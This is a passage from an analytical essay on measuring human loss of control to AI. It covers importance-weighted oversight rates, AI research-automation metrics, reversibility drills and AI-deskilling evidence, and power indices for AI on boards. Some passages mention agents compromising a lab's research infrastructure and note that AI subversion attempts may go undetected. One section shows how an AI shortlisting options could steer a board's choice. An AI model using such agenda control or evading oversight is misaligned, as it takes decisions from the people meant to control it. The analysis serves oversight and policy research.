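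Claude read each call with the surrounding instructions and conversation, and judged how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the customer data, but they checked the method on internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. For instance, a message that an agent is moderating contains a person's words, although nobody is steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests rather than real actions.

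"Involved in some way" is also much weaker than effective oversight. Someone who types an instruction and goes to lunch might qualify.

The drop from 87% to 67% may be the most useful result for a weighted share. In the benefits example, people reviewed the important decisions more often, so weighting by importance lowered the share. Here, weighting would raise it if complex tasks are also the important ones. They may not be, since a compiler can be a hobby project and a one-line edit can bring down a payment system. Anthropic says the drop probably occurs because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

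Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, but these scores don't work as weights in the formula. The weights must reflect how many times worse one action is than another, and the scores only rank actions. Anthropic describes the scores as comparative indicators, not precise measurements. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and sending meeting reminders 1.7, so using the scores as weights would count one retrieval the same as 2.6 reminders.

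The study has better data on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because the company can follow whole sessions there. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A log of approvals would show a steep fall in oversight but miss this rise in interruptions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in, and that oversight depends on whether they are in a position to intervene.

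This seems plausible for programming, where people can test the result before they use it, though experienced users may interrupt more often just because they attempt harder tasks. It is less convincing for law, medicine or finance, where, as Anthropic acknowledges, checking an agent's output can take a lot of effort. Either way, it is a good reason to define e as the probability of catching a bad decision rather than as a record of whether someone approved it.

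A measure of lost human control would especially need the number of calls that are both irreversible and made without human involvement. The headline percentages cover each property separately, so that number could be anywhere from zero to about 8,000 in the sample.

### High-stakes decisions in AI research

AI companies increasingly use AI to do their own research, where a few decisions have large consequences, such as whether to launch a large training run, how to divide computing power between teams, and whether to release a model. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking this automation and its effects. One of their concerns is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen even if people review as much as before, because AI systems may produce more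 work, make more mistakes or take on more important tasks.

Five of the metrics bear directly on the share.

| Metric | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Researchers' accounts of how AI shaped each major decision and what oversight it had | Subjective, and staff may understate AI's role |
| AI permission lists | Which actions AI systems may take, and with what approval | Practice may differ from policy |
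| Oversight retrospectives | How much AI-generated work has defects, by type of review | Some defects stay hidden, and people disagree about what counts as one |
| Oversight red-teaming | The share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's oversight catches | An artificial test, which doesn't show how often AI systems would try |
| AI subversion incidents | The number and severity of real attempts to subvert research | AI systems may avoid detection |

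Together these metrics would supply much of the input to the formula. The survey of high-stakes decisions identifies those with large weights. Permission lists show where e is zero by policy, and the retrospectives and staged attacks give evidence about e elsewhere. None of the metrics provides the weights themselves, though a company that chooses which decisions to survey has already set a threshold for what counts as high-stakes.

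Chan and colleagues suggest that the survey also ask whether an AI system generated the options that people chose from, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. A log of approvals would not record this. A director may sign every decision and still pick from three options that an AI system wrote, using figures it selected. Whether e is close to 1 or 0 for such a decision depends on whether the director would have noticed a bad set of options.

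Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as only low to moderate, because companies would first have to define a high-stakes decision and a way to assess AI's part in it. They rate its sensitivity as high, since the answers could reveal a company's strategy. They suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. The data would still be difficult to verify, because companies would collect most of it themselves, and a company that feared government intervention would have a reason to understate how much it had automated.

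OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the text that coding agents produced was high-level planning.

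These figures measure how much work agents do, which is only loosely related to who makes the decisions. A researcher's intervention could catch a serious error or just supply a missing detail. Text volume is an especially poor guide to decisions, because an agent can write thousands of lines of code for an experiment and then recommend in one line that the company scale it up. In July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training. An unweighted count would treat that decision the same as correcting a typo.

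OpenAI states that people still make the high-stakes decisions: they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It gives no count of these decisions and no breakdown of how AI contributed to them. Chan and colleagues' survey would collect that information.

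## Testing whether delegated functions can be taken back

Suppose two benefits offices each let an AI system decide every claim, with no human review. One still employs assessors who could take over next Monday. The other closed its claims department ten years ago and has no one left who knows how to assess a claim. Both offices make 100% of their decisions without oversight, but the second has lost far more control.

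The third proposal, measuring reversibility, would capture this difference. Delegating a function that people can take back is a choice, much like hiring a contractor, but it becomes a loss of control if they can't take it back. Measuring reversibility doesn't penalise an institution for using a good AI system, and it identifies what went wrong in the prosperous country that cannot change course, where every attempt to replace the systems failed. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

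### Time, quality and cost

Reversibility can be defined as a probability:

R(t, q, c) = P(people can resume the function within time t, at quality q or better, for cost c or less)

loss = 1 − R

The loss ranges from 0, if people could certainly resume the work on those terms, to 1, if they certainly could not. R is undefined until someone chooses t, q and c. Here are invented estimates for a benefits office that wants 95% of claims decided correctly and can spend $5 million on returning the work to people.

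| Time allowed | Reversibility | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 5% | 0.95 |
| Six months | 60% | 0.40 |
| Three years | 95% | 0.05 |

The measured loss for the same office is nearly total or nearly zero, depending on the deadline. The consequences of a gap in service can guide the choice of deadline. If claimants start missing rent after two weeks without money, the office needs to be able to resume within that time, whereas a historical archive could probably wait three years. A regulator could also publish the whole curve and let readers pick a deadline. Combining several functions into one figure would still require weights, as it did for decisions.

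R measures whether people could take a function back, not whether they would realise that they should. An office with many idle assessors would score well even if nobody checked the AI system's decisions. Reversibility therefore complements the catch rate but can't replace it.

### Actions, systems and institutions

People use "irreversible" for several different problems. One is an action that nobody can undo, such as an AI agent sending an email or a payment. These made up 0.8% of tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, focus on decisions that would be very hard to reverse, such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure, and argue that AI systems should have no authority over them. That rule wouldn't stop the benefits office from losing the ability to handle claims itself. An AI system could do the work for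 twenty years, with every mistake correctable on appeal, and in that time the last person able to do the job could retire.

R measures an institution's loss of the staff and knowledge it needs to do the work itself. A system can also be dangerous to switch off, which is a separate problem. If the software that runs a town's harbour gates stopped during a storm, the town might flood, even if a full crew could be working the gates by hand an hour later. A backup system would solve that problem, but it would not restore lost staff or knowledge.

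In March 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and set a six-month phase-out of its Claude models. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, swapping one AI model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes users who were delaying the switch and warnings that recertifying systems could take months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) quotes users who gave that longer estimate. These were forecasts, some of them from people who disliked the order, and they concern a change of supplier. Returning the work to people would presumably have been harder still.

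### Skill decay without an incident

Suppose the benefits office stops assessing claims by hand, and each year it loses 10% of its remaining manual capacity as staff retire, leave or forget how to do the work. It needs 60% of its original capacity to resume manual assessment. It has 66% left after four years (0.9⁴) and 59% after five (0.9⁵). By this standard, the delegation becomes irreversible late in the fifth year. The AI system is still working then and claimants are still receiving their money, so nobody files an incident report.

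The date depends heavily on the rate of decay. At 5% a year the office would take almost ten years to reach the threshold, and at 20% a little over two.

In practice, nobody would know the requirement was exactly 60%. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 70%, R is the chance that the remaining capacity meets it.

| Years since the handover | Manual capacity left | Reversibility | Loss |
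|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 66% | 78% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 59% | 45% | 0.55 |
| 6 | 53% | 16% | 0.84 |
| 7 | 48% | 0% | 1 |

The loss is zero for three years and total four years later, although capacity declines at the same rate throughout. The share of decisions made without oversight stays at 100%, so tracking it would give no warning of the loss.

The table applies to an office that has to resume the work immediately. With more time, the office could train new assessors. If it can rebuild ten percentage points of capacity a year, it would need about a month to get back to 60% if it starts after year five. If it starts after year ten, when only 35% is left, it would need two and a half years. The delay could be longer because new assessors usually learn from experienced ones, who have left by then.

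### Doctors working without their AI

The 10% is invented, and real rates of decay are hard to find. Much of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

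Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it for only some examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later rate is 79% of the earlier one, so these doctors would fail a drill requiring 90% of their former performance but pass one requiring 75%.

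AI may not have caused the drop. The study was observational, and the centres' workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed to the workload as a possible explanation. Doctors using the tool also found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below their unaided rate before it was introduced. That could be chance, but a loss of unaided skill would not obviously explain it. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse.

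A Norwegian trial came closer to testing reversibility because it removed the AI after a period of use. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. They used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, though they had gained many more months of practice in the meantime. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since those doctors were still using AI in other examinations.

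That is plausible, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Pedersen and colleagues caution that ordinary learning over such a long period could hide a loss of skill. A later review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

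None of these doctors had delegated the examination. They still steered the camera and looked at the screen, and in Poland and Japan they regularly worked without AI, which may have kept them in practice. Staff at a benefits office where nobody has opened a file for five years could lose skill much faster. Good results with the AI switched on would not show whether people could still do the work without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at US veterans' hospitals that installed the tool. An accompanying editorial warned that the tool might hide trainees' lack of skill until someone removed it.

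### Organisations that went back

Some companies have already had to take work back from machines. In March 2019 a ransomware attack disabled computers across Norsk Hydro, an aluminium producer, and some of its plants switched to manual operation. These were ordinary industrial and office computers, not AI, and the plants still had their workers. An outage would be a much harder test in a function that no longer had staff.

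Ford is a better example of rebuilding lost expertise. In June 2026 the company said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI tools for quality control had not performed as expected (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company ... wants you back*). Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought that AI and a set of design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product (Illingworth, 2026, *The Work AI Handed Back*). Chief executive Jim Farley said lower warranty and recall costs had benefited Ford by hundreds of millions of dollars.

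How long this took matters most for R, and accounts differ. Illingworth describes Ford putting the engineers back on quality in June. According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), Ford had hired, promoted or brought them back over the previous three years. If the second account is right, Ford would pass a test with a three-year deadline but might fail one with a six-month deadline. Ford also kept using AI, so it took back only part of the function.

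Surveys suggest that such reversals are common, but the surveys are a poor basis for estimating R. SHL, a company that sells employment tests, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK. SmarterArticles reports that 16% said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back. Taken literally, that would mean tens of millions of people, which is hard to believe. The figure is also a share of all respondents, although the headline of *AI rebounding* (Hong, 2026) makes the US figure of about 19% sound like a share of the workers whom AI had replaced.

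The answers about terms are more useful. Of those asked to return, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 8% would refuse whatever the terms. SHL surveyed only people with jobs, so it missed retired people, who may have the rarest knowledge. Some employers may not want the same people back. The research firm Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower wages, according to Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*. People would then be doing the work again, but they might not know how the institution used to do it.

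News reports are also a biased sample, because they cover companies that rehire their engineers but probably omit those that couldn't find any or never noticed that they needed them.

### The value of an option nobody uses

Keeping assessors who may never assess a claim may be worthwhile because it preserves the option of giving the work back to them. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on wild land before anyone knows how valuable it will turn out to be. Waiting leaves open the option to build later, but building permanently removes the option to preserve the land. They showed that even a decision-maker who doesn't mind taking risks should count the loss of that option against building.

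The same reasoning applies to delegation. Suppose the benefits office will learn within a year whether its AI system is any good. There is an 80% chance that the system will save $100 million over its lifetime and a 20% chance that its errors will cost $150 million more than it saves. If the office can't go back, delegating is worth

0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $150 million = $50 million.

If the office can go back as soon as it discovers a problem, it avoids the loss, and delegating is worth 0.8 × $100 million, or $80 million. The ability to go back is therefore worth $30 million. Spending $10 million to keep enough assessors is a good investment, even though there is an 80% chance that the office will never need them.

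In this argument, keeping the assessors has value only if the office could find out that the system was failing. Like the first proposal, the calculation would also give the option no value if the system never made errors. But people can change their minds about what they want. A new government might want different rules about who deserves help, and an office that can neither alter its system nor work without it could not apply them, however accurately the system applied the old ones.

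### Drills and exit plans

The most direct way to estimate R is to have people do the work. Without warning, the office could give 200 randomly chosen claims to assessors who can't see the AI system's answers. The system would still decide the claims, so no claimant would have to wait. Independent experts would mark the assessors' decisions, and the office would record the time and cost. The office passes if the marks, time and cost all meet the standard.

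An office that passed eight drills out of ten would have an estimated R of 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.44 to 0.97. At one drill a year, collecting even this much evidence would take a decade, and the true R may change a lot in that time. Drills also help the office by keeping people in practice, but this makes the results weak evidence about functions that nobody drills.

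A sample of 200 claims tests whether people still have the skill to do the work, but not whether there are enough of them, which for some functions is the only problem. If one moderator could make 500 decisions a day, making the EU platforms' 21 million daily moderation decisions by hand would take 42,000 moderators working every day. People never did the work at that volume, so whoever designs the drill has to decide how much of it people should be able to resume.

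Financial firms in the EU have to do something similar. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), available on EUR-Lex, requires them to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions, so that they can leave a provider without disrupting their business or lowering the quality of service to clients. Firms must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Their contracts must include a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running. *Article 10 Exit from and termination of the contractual arrangements*, part of a supplementary regulation available on Springlex, also requires the plans to be realistic, be based on plausible scenarios and take account of persistent interruptions and unexpected terminations.

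These rules get banks into the habit of testing, but a bank could satisfy them even if no one there could do the work by hand. DORA lets a firm either move a service to another provider or bring it in-house. A plan to replace one AI credit-scoring service with another is therefore valid, even if the bank no longer has any loan officers. An in-house replacement could also be an AI system. DORA's exit requirement applies to outside providers, so a system that the bank built itself would need a separate test.

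DORA's register of contracts comes closer to the definition of R because it has a field for how difficult it would be to bring a function back or move it to a substitute. According to the software vendor Copla's help pages, each firm defines the grades for this field itself, so two banks could give the same grade to very different situations. Regulators could make the field much more useful by specifying a deadline and a quality standard, and by asking whether people would do the work.

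### When every institution has to go back

Drills test one institution at a time, but the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues described may make delegation irreversible. Shu and Wei model a related process in which tasks go to whoever offers the best quality for the cost, with a bonus for fitting in with the surrounding work. The bonus grows with use, so a modest lead in efficiency can turn into dominance. They assume this feedback and do not estimate it from data, so the model shows how lock-in could happen but not how strong it is.

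Suppose ten insurers use AI to handle claims for $5 each, where human assessors would cost $50 a claim. Every insurer keeps a few assessors and passes its drill, but none could return to human assessment for a year, because its customers would leave for the other nine. The definition of R can cover this case if c is the most a firm could spend and still stay in business while its rivals remain automated. All ten would fail by that standard, but a drill that recorded only the assessors' wages would not reveal this.

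A regulator could remove the competitive penalty by ordering all ten insurers to go back to human assessors at the same time, at least if no foreign insurer could take their customers. But the insurers would then compete for staff. If each needed to rehire 50 former assessors and only 200 were available, only four of the ten could go back. An outage at a shared AI provider would cause the same shortage without warning.

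Financial regulators look at part of this problem. Under DORA, firms must consider whether a provider would be hard to replace and whether they depend on it for several critical functions. Under the rules in Advisera's *CDR 2024-1502 Article 5*, European supervisors also assess the share of financial firms that have no alternative provider with enough capacity, or that would find it highly difficult to migrate. This measure covers the whole sector, but it again counts replacement providers, not people. A similar measure for human work would need two versions of R for each function, one for a single institution returning to human work and one for a whole sector returning at once. The insurers fail the first because of their rivals' prices and the second because there are too few assessors, and their individual drills would reveal neither failure.

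## Measuring how concentrated decision power is

The fourth proposal measures who can make the final decision. For example, a benefits office that has kept its assessors can return claims to them only if someone with the authority to order that change does so. If that authority has passed to the AI system or its supplier, the office cannot make the change itself, even though it still has the assessors.

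The main argument for measuring concentration is that someone can hold the power to decide without using it. A supplier that could change the rules for every benefit claim in a country has that power even in years when it changes nothing, so a modeller can measure it without waiting for an accident. This concentration may not show up in the other measures. If a country's 1,000 banks leave all their lending to AI, the share of loans decided without oversight is 100% whether they use 1,000 different systems or the same one. But if they share a system, one update could change every lending decision in the country.

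Some of the evidence is also easy to get. Charters, voting rules, shareholdings and software permissions set out who may decide what, and the dates of any changes could go in an event table. But they don't always describe who decides in practice, as in the prosperous country that cannot change course even though ministers still hold every vote.

### Shares of decisions, layer by layer

The simplest tool is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

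H = Σ sᵢ²

Ten agencies that each make a tenth of a government's decisions score 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and a single agency that makes them all scores 1.0. If all ten rely on one AI model, the agency layer still scores 0.1 but the model layer scores 1.0.

Real supply chains have more layers. For example, ten agencies might use five models from two developers, and all the models might run in one company's data centres.

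| Layer | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies | Ten of 10% | 0.10 |
| AI models | Five of 20% | 0.20 |
| Model developers | 60% and 40% | 0.52 |
| Data-centre company | 100% | 1.00 |

The score should come from the layer where somebody can change outcomes without anyone else's agreement. If each agency tests every update and can override its model, the agencies hold that power and 0.10 is a fair score. If updates take effect overnight and nobody would notice a bad one, the developers hold it. The data-centre company could halt every decision but probably couldn't choose who gets a benefit, so its score of 1.00 reflects only the power to stop decisions. A modeller could publish the score for every layer, but would still have to choose how to weight the decisions.

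The index also ignores who holds the shares, which is a more serious problem for measuring lost control. If a government closes its only benefits agency and divides the work equally among ten AI systems from ten developers, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.1. The lower score indicates that power over benefits decisions is more widely spread, even though people no longer hold any of it.

Shares can also be a poor measure of power. Two shareholders with 51% and 49% of the votes score 0.50, the same as two equal shareholders, but under majority rule the one with 51% decides everything.

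### Counting pivotal votes

The Banzhaf power index starts from a list of every winning coalition, meaning every group with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is pivotal in a winning coalition if the proposal would fail without that member's votes. Each member's index is the number of coalitions in which that member is pivotal, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

Suppose a board has three human members with 30 votes each and an AI system with 10, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. Any two people can pass it with or without the AI system, which gives six winning coalitions with two pivotal people in each. When all three people agree, nobody is pivotal. Each person therefore has 4 of the 12 pivotal positions, or a third of the power. The AI system has none, because its 10 votes never turn a losing side into a winning one.

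Now change the people's votes to 40, 30 and 20, and leave the AI system with 10.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Pivotal members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, AI | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, AI | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, AI | 60 | B, C, AI |
| A, B, C, AI | 100 | None |

There are again 12 pivotal positions. A has five, B and C have three each, and the AI system has one, so it now holds a twelfth of the power with the same 10 votes. The Herfindahl index of the votes rises only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.30.

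The AI system's share of pivotal positions would be a reasonable loss measure for a single board. It is zero when no AI system can change an outcome and 100% when only AI systems can. But calculating it correctly requires knowing the exact decision rule. The lawyer John Banzhaf used the index in 1965 to argue that a county board in New York was unfair, because three of its six members were never pivotal if a proposal needed 16 votes. The board required 19, and at 19 all three are sometimes pivotal. The rule would be much harder to determine for an informal arrangement between a ministry's staff and its software than for a six-member board with a written rule.

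The index also assumes that each member votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. Napel and Widgrén (2002) explain in *Strategic Power Revisited* that counting pivotal positions in this way implies this assumption. They add that real votes are rarely independent, because members negotiate and have stable preferences.

With AI on the board, or advising it, the assumption could fail badly. In the earlier example, the AI system had 10 votes and no power. If one person starts voting as the system recommends, it controls 40 votes and has a third of the power. If two people do, it controls 70 votes and has all the power. An index calculated from the written rules would still be zero in both cases, because the rules haven't changed. Copies of one model can also act as a bloc. On a board of three people and two AI systems with one vote each, the two systems have 40% of the power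 if they vote independently and 50% if they always vote together.

Voting records show who agreed with whom, which is not enough to tell who influenced whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes a committee member called Zelig, who has no opinions and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three that decides by majority, Zelig is always on the winning side but has no real influence. An AI adviser that had learned to predict what a board wanted would have the same perfect record. Napel and Widgrén similarly criticise an earlier index that rated members as more powerful if outcomes tended to be close to what they wanted. In one of their examples, the index gave the highest rating to a voter who always preferred the status quo, even though that voter had no more votes than the other two.

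### Moon and Boudreaux's model of coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux, of the US research organisation RAND, published a model in April 2026 that tracks which groups can decide. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. A coalition is decisive for option x over option y if the whole group ranks x above y whenever everyone in the coalition does, regardless of what the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it being decisive. On the board with 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, there are three minimal decisive coalitions: A and B; A and C; and B, C and the AI system.

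Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. They also identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. Fewer people may take part in decisions ("human disenfranchisement"), AI systems may join the deciding group ("AI enfranchisement"), or AI systems may shape which options reach the people who decide ("AI agenda control").

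The metrics are easy to calculate for an invented board that starts with five people, has one vote per member and decides by majority.

| Board | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Two people lose their seats | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI systems replace two people | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Two AI systems join the five people | 35 | 4 | 5 |
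| Five people, with an AI system choosing their options | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The size and number of minimal coalitions can mislead without their composition. When two AI systems join, the number of minimal coalitions rises from 10 to 35 and each needs four members instead of three, so power looks more widely distributed. But the proportion of coalitions made up only of people falls from 100% to 14%. Composition alone would miss the two people who lost their seats. None of the columns changes when an AI system starts choosing the options, at least if the modeller looks only at the final vote.

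The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Nobody can then settle anything without the agreement of all its members. If the coalition has just one member, that member is a dictator in the sense used in the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can do all of the following: work for any set of individual rankings, always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, compare each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, and avoid having a dictator. If the coalition has several members, it resembles what the philosopher Allan Gibbard called an oligarchy, of which a dictatorship is the one-member case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an oligarchy gets whatever all its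 members strictly prefer, and each member can block a result.

Arrow's theorem is about which rules are logically possible, so it helps describe the end state but gives no reason to expect a society to drift towards it. That reason has to come from the three routes. The end state also isn't always bad. If a club's members must all agree on everything, its single minimal coalition is the whole club. A single minimal coalition is alarming only if it is small or includes few people, so a modeller needs all three metrics to track how close an institution is to the end state.

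In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. A theorem by Yotam Gafni (2025) supports a version of the first reason. Gafni asked which voting rules could survive being used to vote on their own replacement. If members expect everyone's preferences to be independent and to lean no particular way, only a dictatorship is safe from every possible replacement. Members could vote to replace any other rule, but possibly with one that gave AI systems more power. The theorem doesn't cover ways of removing a dictator without a vote.

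Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing how AI systems affect the number of people in decisive coalitions, and monitoring who belongs to them over the long term. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat coalition composition as a dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security. For areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, they want policymakers to consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions.

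The choice of minimum would matter. On the board with three people and two AI systems, every minimal coalition includes at least one person, so the board meets a minimum of one. It fails a minimum of two, because three of its ten minimal coalitions consist of one person and both AI systems. A minimum also wouldn't ensure that the people understood what they were approving. Boudreaux suggests watching trends such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

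### Choosing the options

Agenda control is the hardest kind of power for all these tools to measure. For example, a five-person board must choose one of ten sites for a hospital. An AI system with no vote reads all ten proposals and shows the board only two. The system's Banzhaf score is zero because it is never pivotal.

The system has nearly all the power if it knows the members' preferences. It can get the board to choose a particular site by pairing that site with one that would lose to it in a majority vote. At most one of the ten sites would lose to all the others, since of any two sites one must beat the other. The system can therefore get the board to choose any of at least nine of the ten sites, even though every vote is free and fair. Even a system that had no aims of its own and picked the two sites at random would affect the outcome, because the board's favourite would reach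 the board only one time in five.

Showing people every option doesn't necessarily solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of Arrow's theorem begins with three voters who rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, an AI system that only scheduled the votes could choose any outcome, because starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

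In the 1962 essay "Two Faces of Power", Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that looking at who wins open disputes misses the power to keep issues from coming up. A textbook from SLCC Pressbooks calls this the second dimension of power, and notes that researchers like the first, the power to win open disputes, because they can observe it. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) argued that no index like Banzhaf's, however sophisticated, can take account of agenda-setting power. For example, national ministers vote on EU laws in the Council, where the European Commission has no vote, but they can usually vote only on laws that the Commission has proposed.

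That objection is right about an index that counts only the final vote, but a modeller can instead define winning as getting a particular one of the ten sites built. Three board members can then no longer win by themselves, because the AI system can leave their site off the list. Every minimal winning coalition now consists of three people and the AI system. The AI system is pivotal in all 16 winning coalitions and each person in six, so its Banzhaf score rises from zero to 16/46, or about 35%. This is still too low for a system that can get any of nine sites chosen, because the index treats the members' votes as coin tosses and the system can predict them.

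Napel and Widgrén suggest a more general measure of a participant's power. It compares the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome" that the participant could have brought about by acting differently, averaged over many situations. This covers both voting and agenda-setting, and the older indices are special cases of it. They also defend those indices for purposes such as designing fair voting weights, where members' current preferences should be ignored. Predicting real decisions requires taking those preferences into account. A model of lost control is mostly concerned with prediction, so it would need evidence about preferences and procedures as well as the rules.

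An institution could collect some of that evidence by testing a random sample of 100 decisions. In each, the board would choose from the AI system's shortlist and then see the full list before its choice became final. If the board switched 30 times, then without the full list, the shortlist would have changed the outcome in about 30% of decisions. The true figure could be higher, because people tend to stick with their first choice. The test would also measure only how much the system changed outcomes, and the system may have been able to change them much more.

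*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate options that someone covertly suppresses from options that a general bias in the system keeps out, and argues that their approach doesn't help empirical research. With AI, the distinction affects what can be measured. If an AI system considers ten sites for a new hospital and shows two, its logs can record the other eight. If its training makes it unlikely to generate the option of refurbishing the old hospital, there is no discarded option to find. People would have to draw up their own list to notice the gap, and they may not be good at that after years of relying on shortlists.

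### Rate, impact and reach

Votes and shortlists are only part of how power works in an organisation where AI systems act directly. In May 2026, Shu and Wei proposed a measure for any person, institution or AI system that makes decisions. They call it "decision-energy density":

decision power = rate × average impact × reach

Rate is the number of decisions per unit of time, and reach is the number of places or processes in which each decision takes effect. "Control mass" is rate times reach, multiplied by the fraction of decisions that can change things without anyone outside being able to reverse them in substance.

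| | Ministry | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 20 | 2,000 |
| Average impact | 50 | 1 |
| Reach | 1 | 10 |
| Decision power | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraction without outside reversal | 50% | 2% |
| Control mass | 500 | 400 |

Shu and Wei call whoever has the largest control mass the "sovereignty node". Here the ministry is the sovereignty node, although the AI system has 20 times its decision power. If cuts to the appeals service raised the AI system's fraction from 2% to 3%, its control mass would be 600 and it would become the sovereignty node.

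Multiplying rate by reach has the advantage that the product doesn't depend on how a modeller divides up the decisions. A modeller could count the marketplace employee's ban, which removes two million listings, as one decision with a reach of two million or as two million decisions with a reach of one.

However, the measure also requires a number for impact, the same weight that was missing when counting decisions. It multiplies averages too, which can give the wrong total. Suppose an AI system makes 990 trivial decisions that nobody can reverse, each with an impact of 1, and 10 important ones that people can always reverse, each with an impact of 100. With a reach of 1, the formula gives a control mass of about 1,970, but the irreversible decisions have a total impact of only 990. Calculating a value for each decision and then adding the values would avoid this error.

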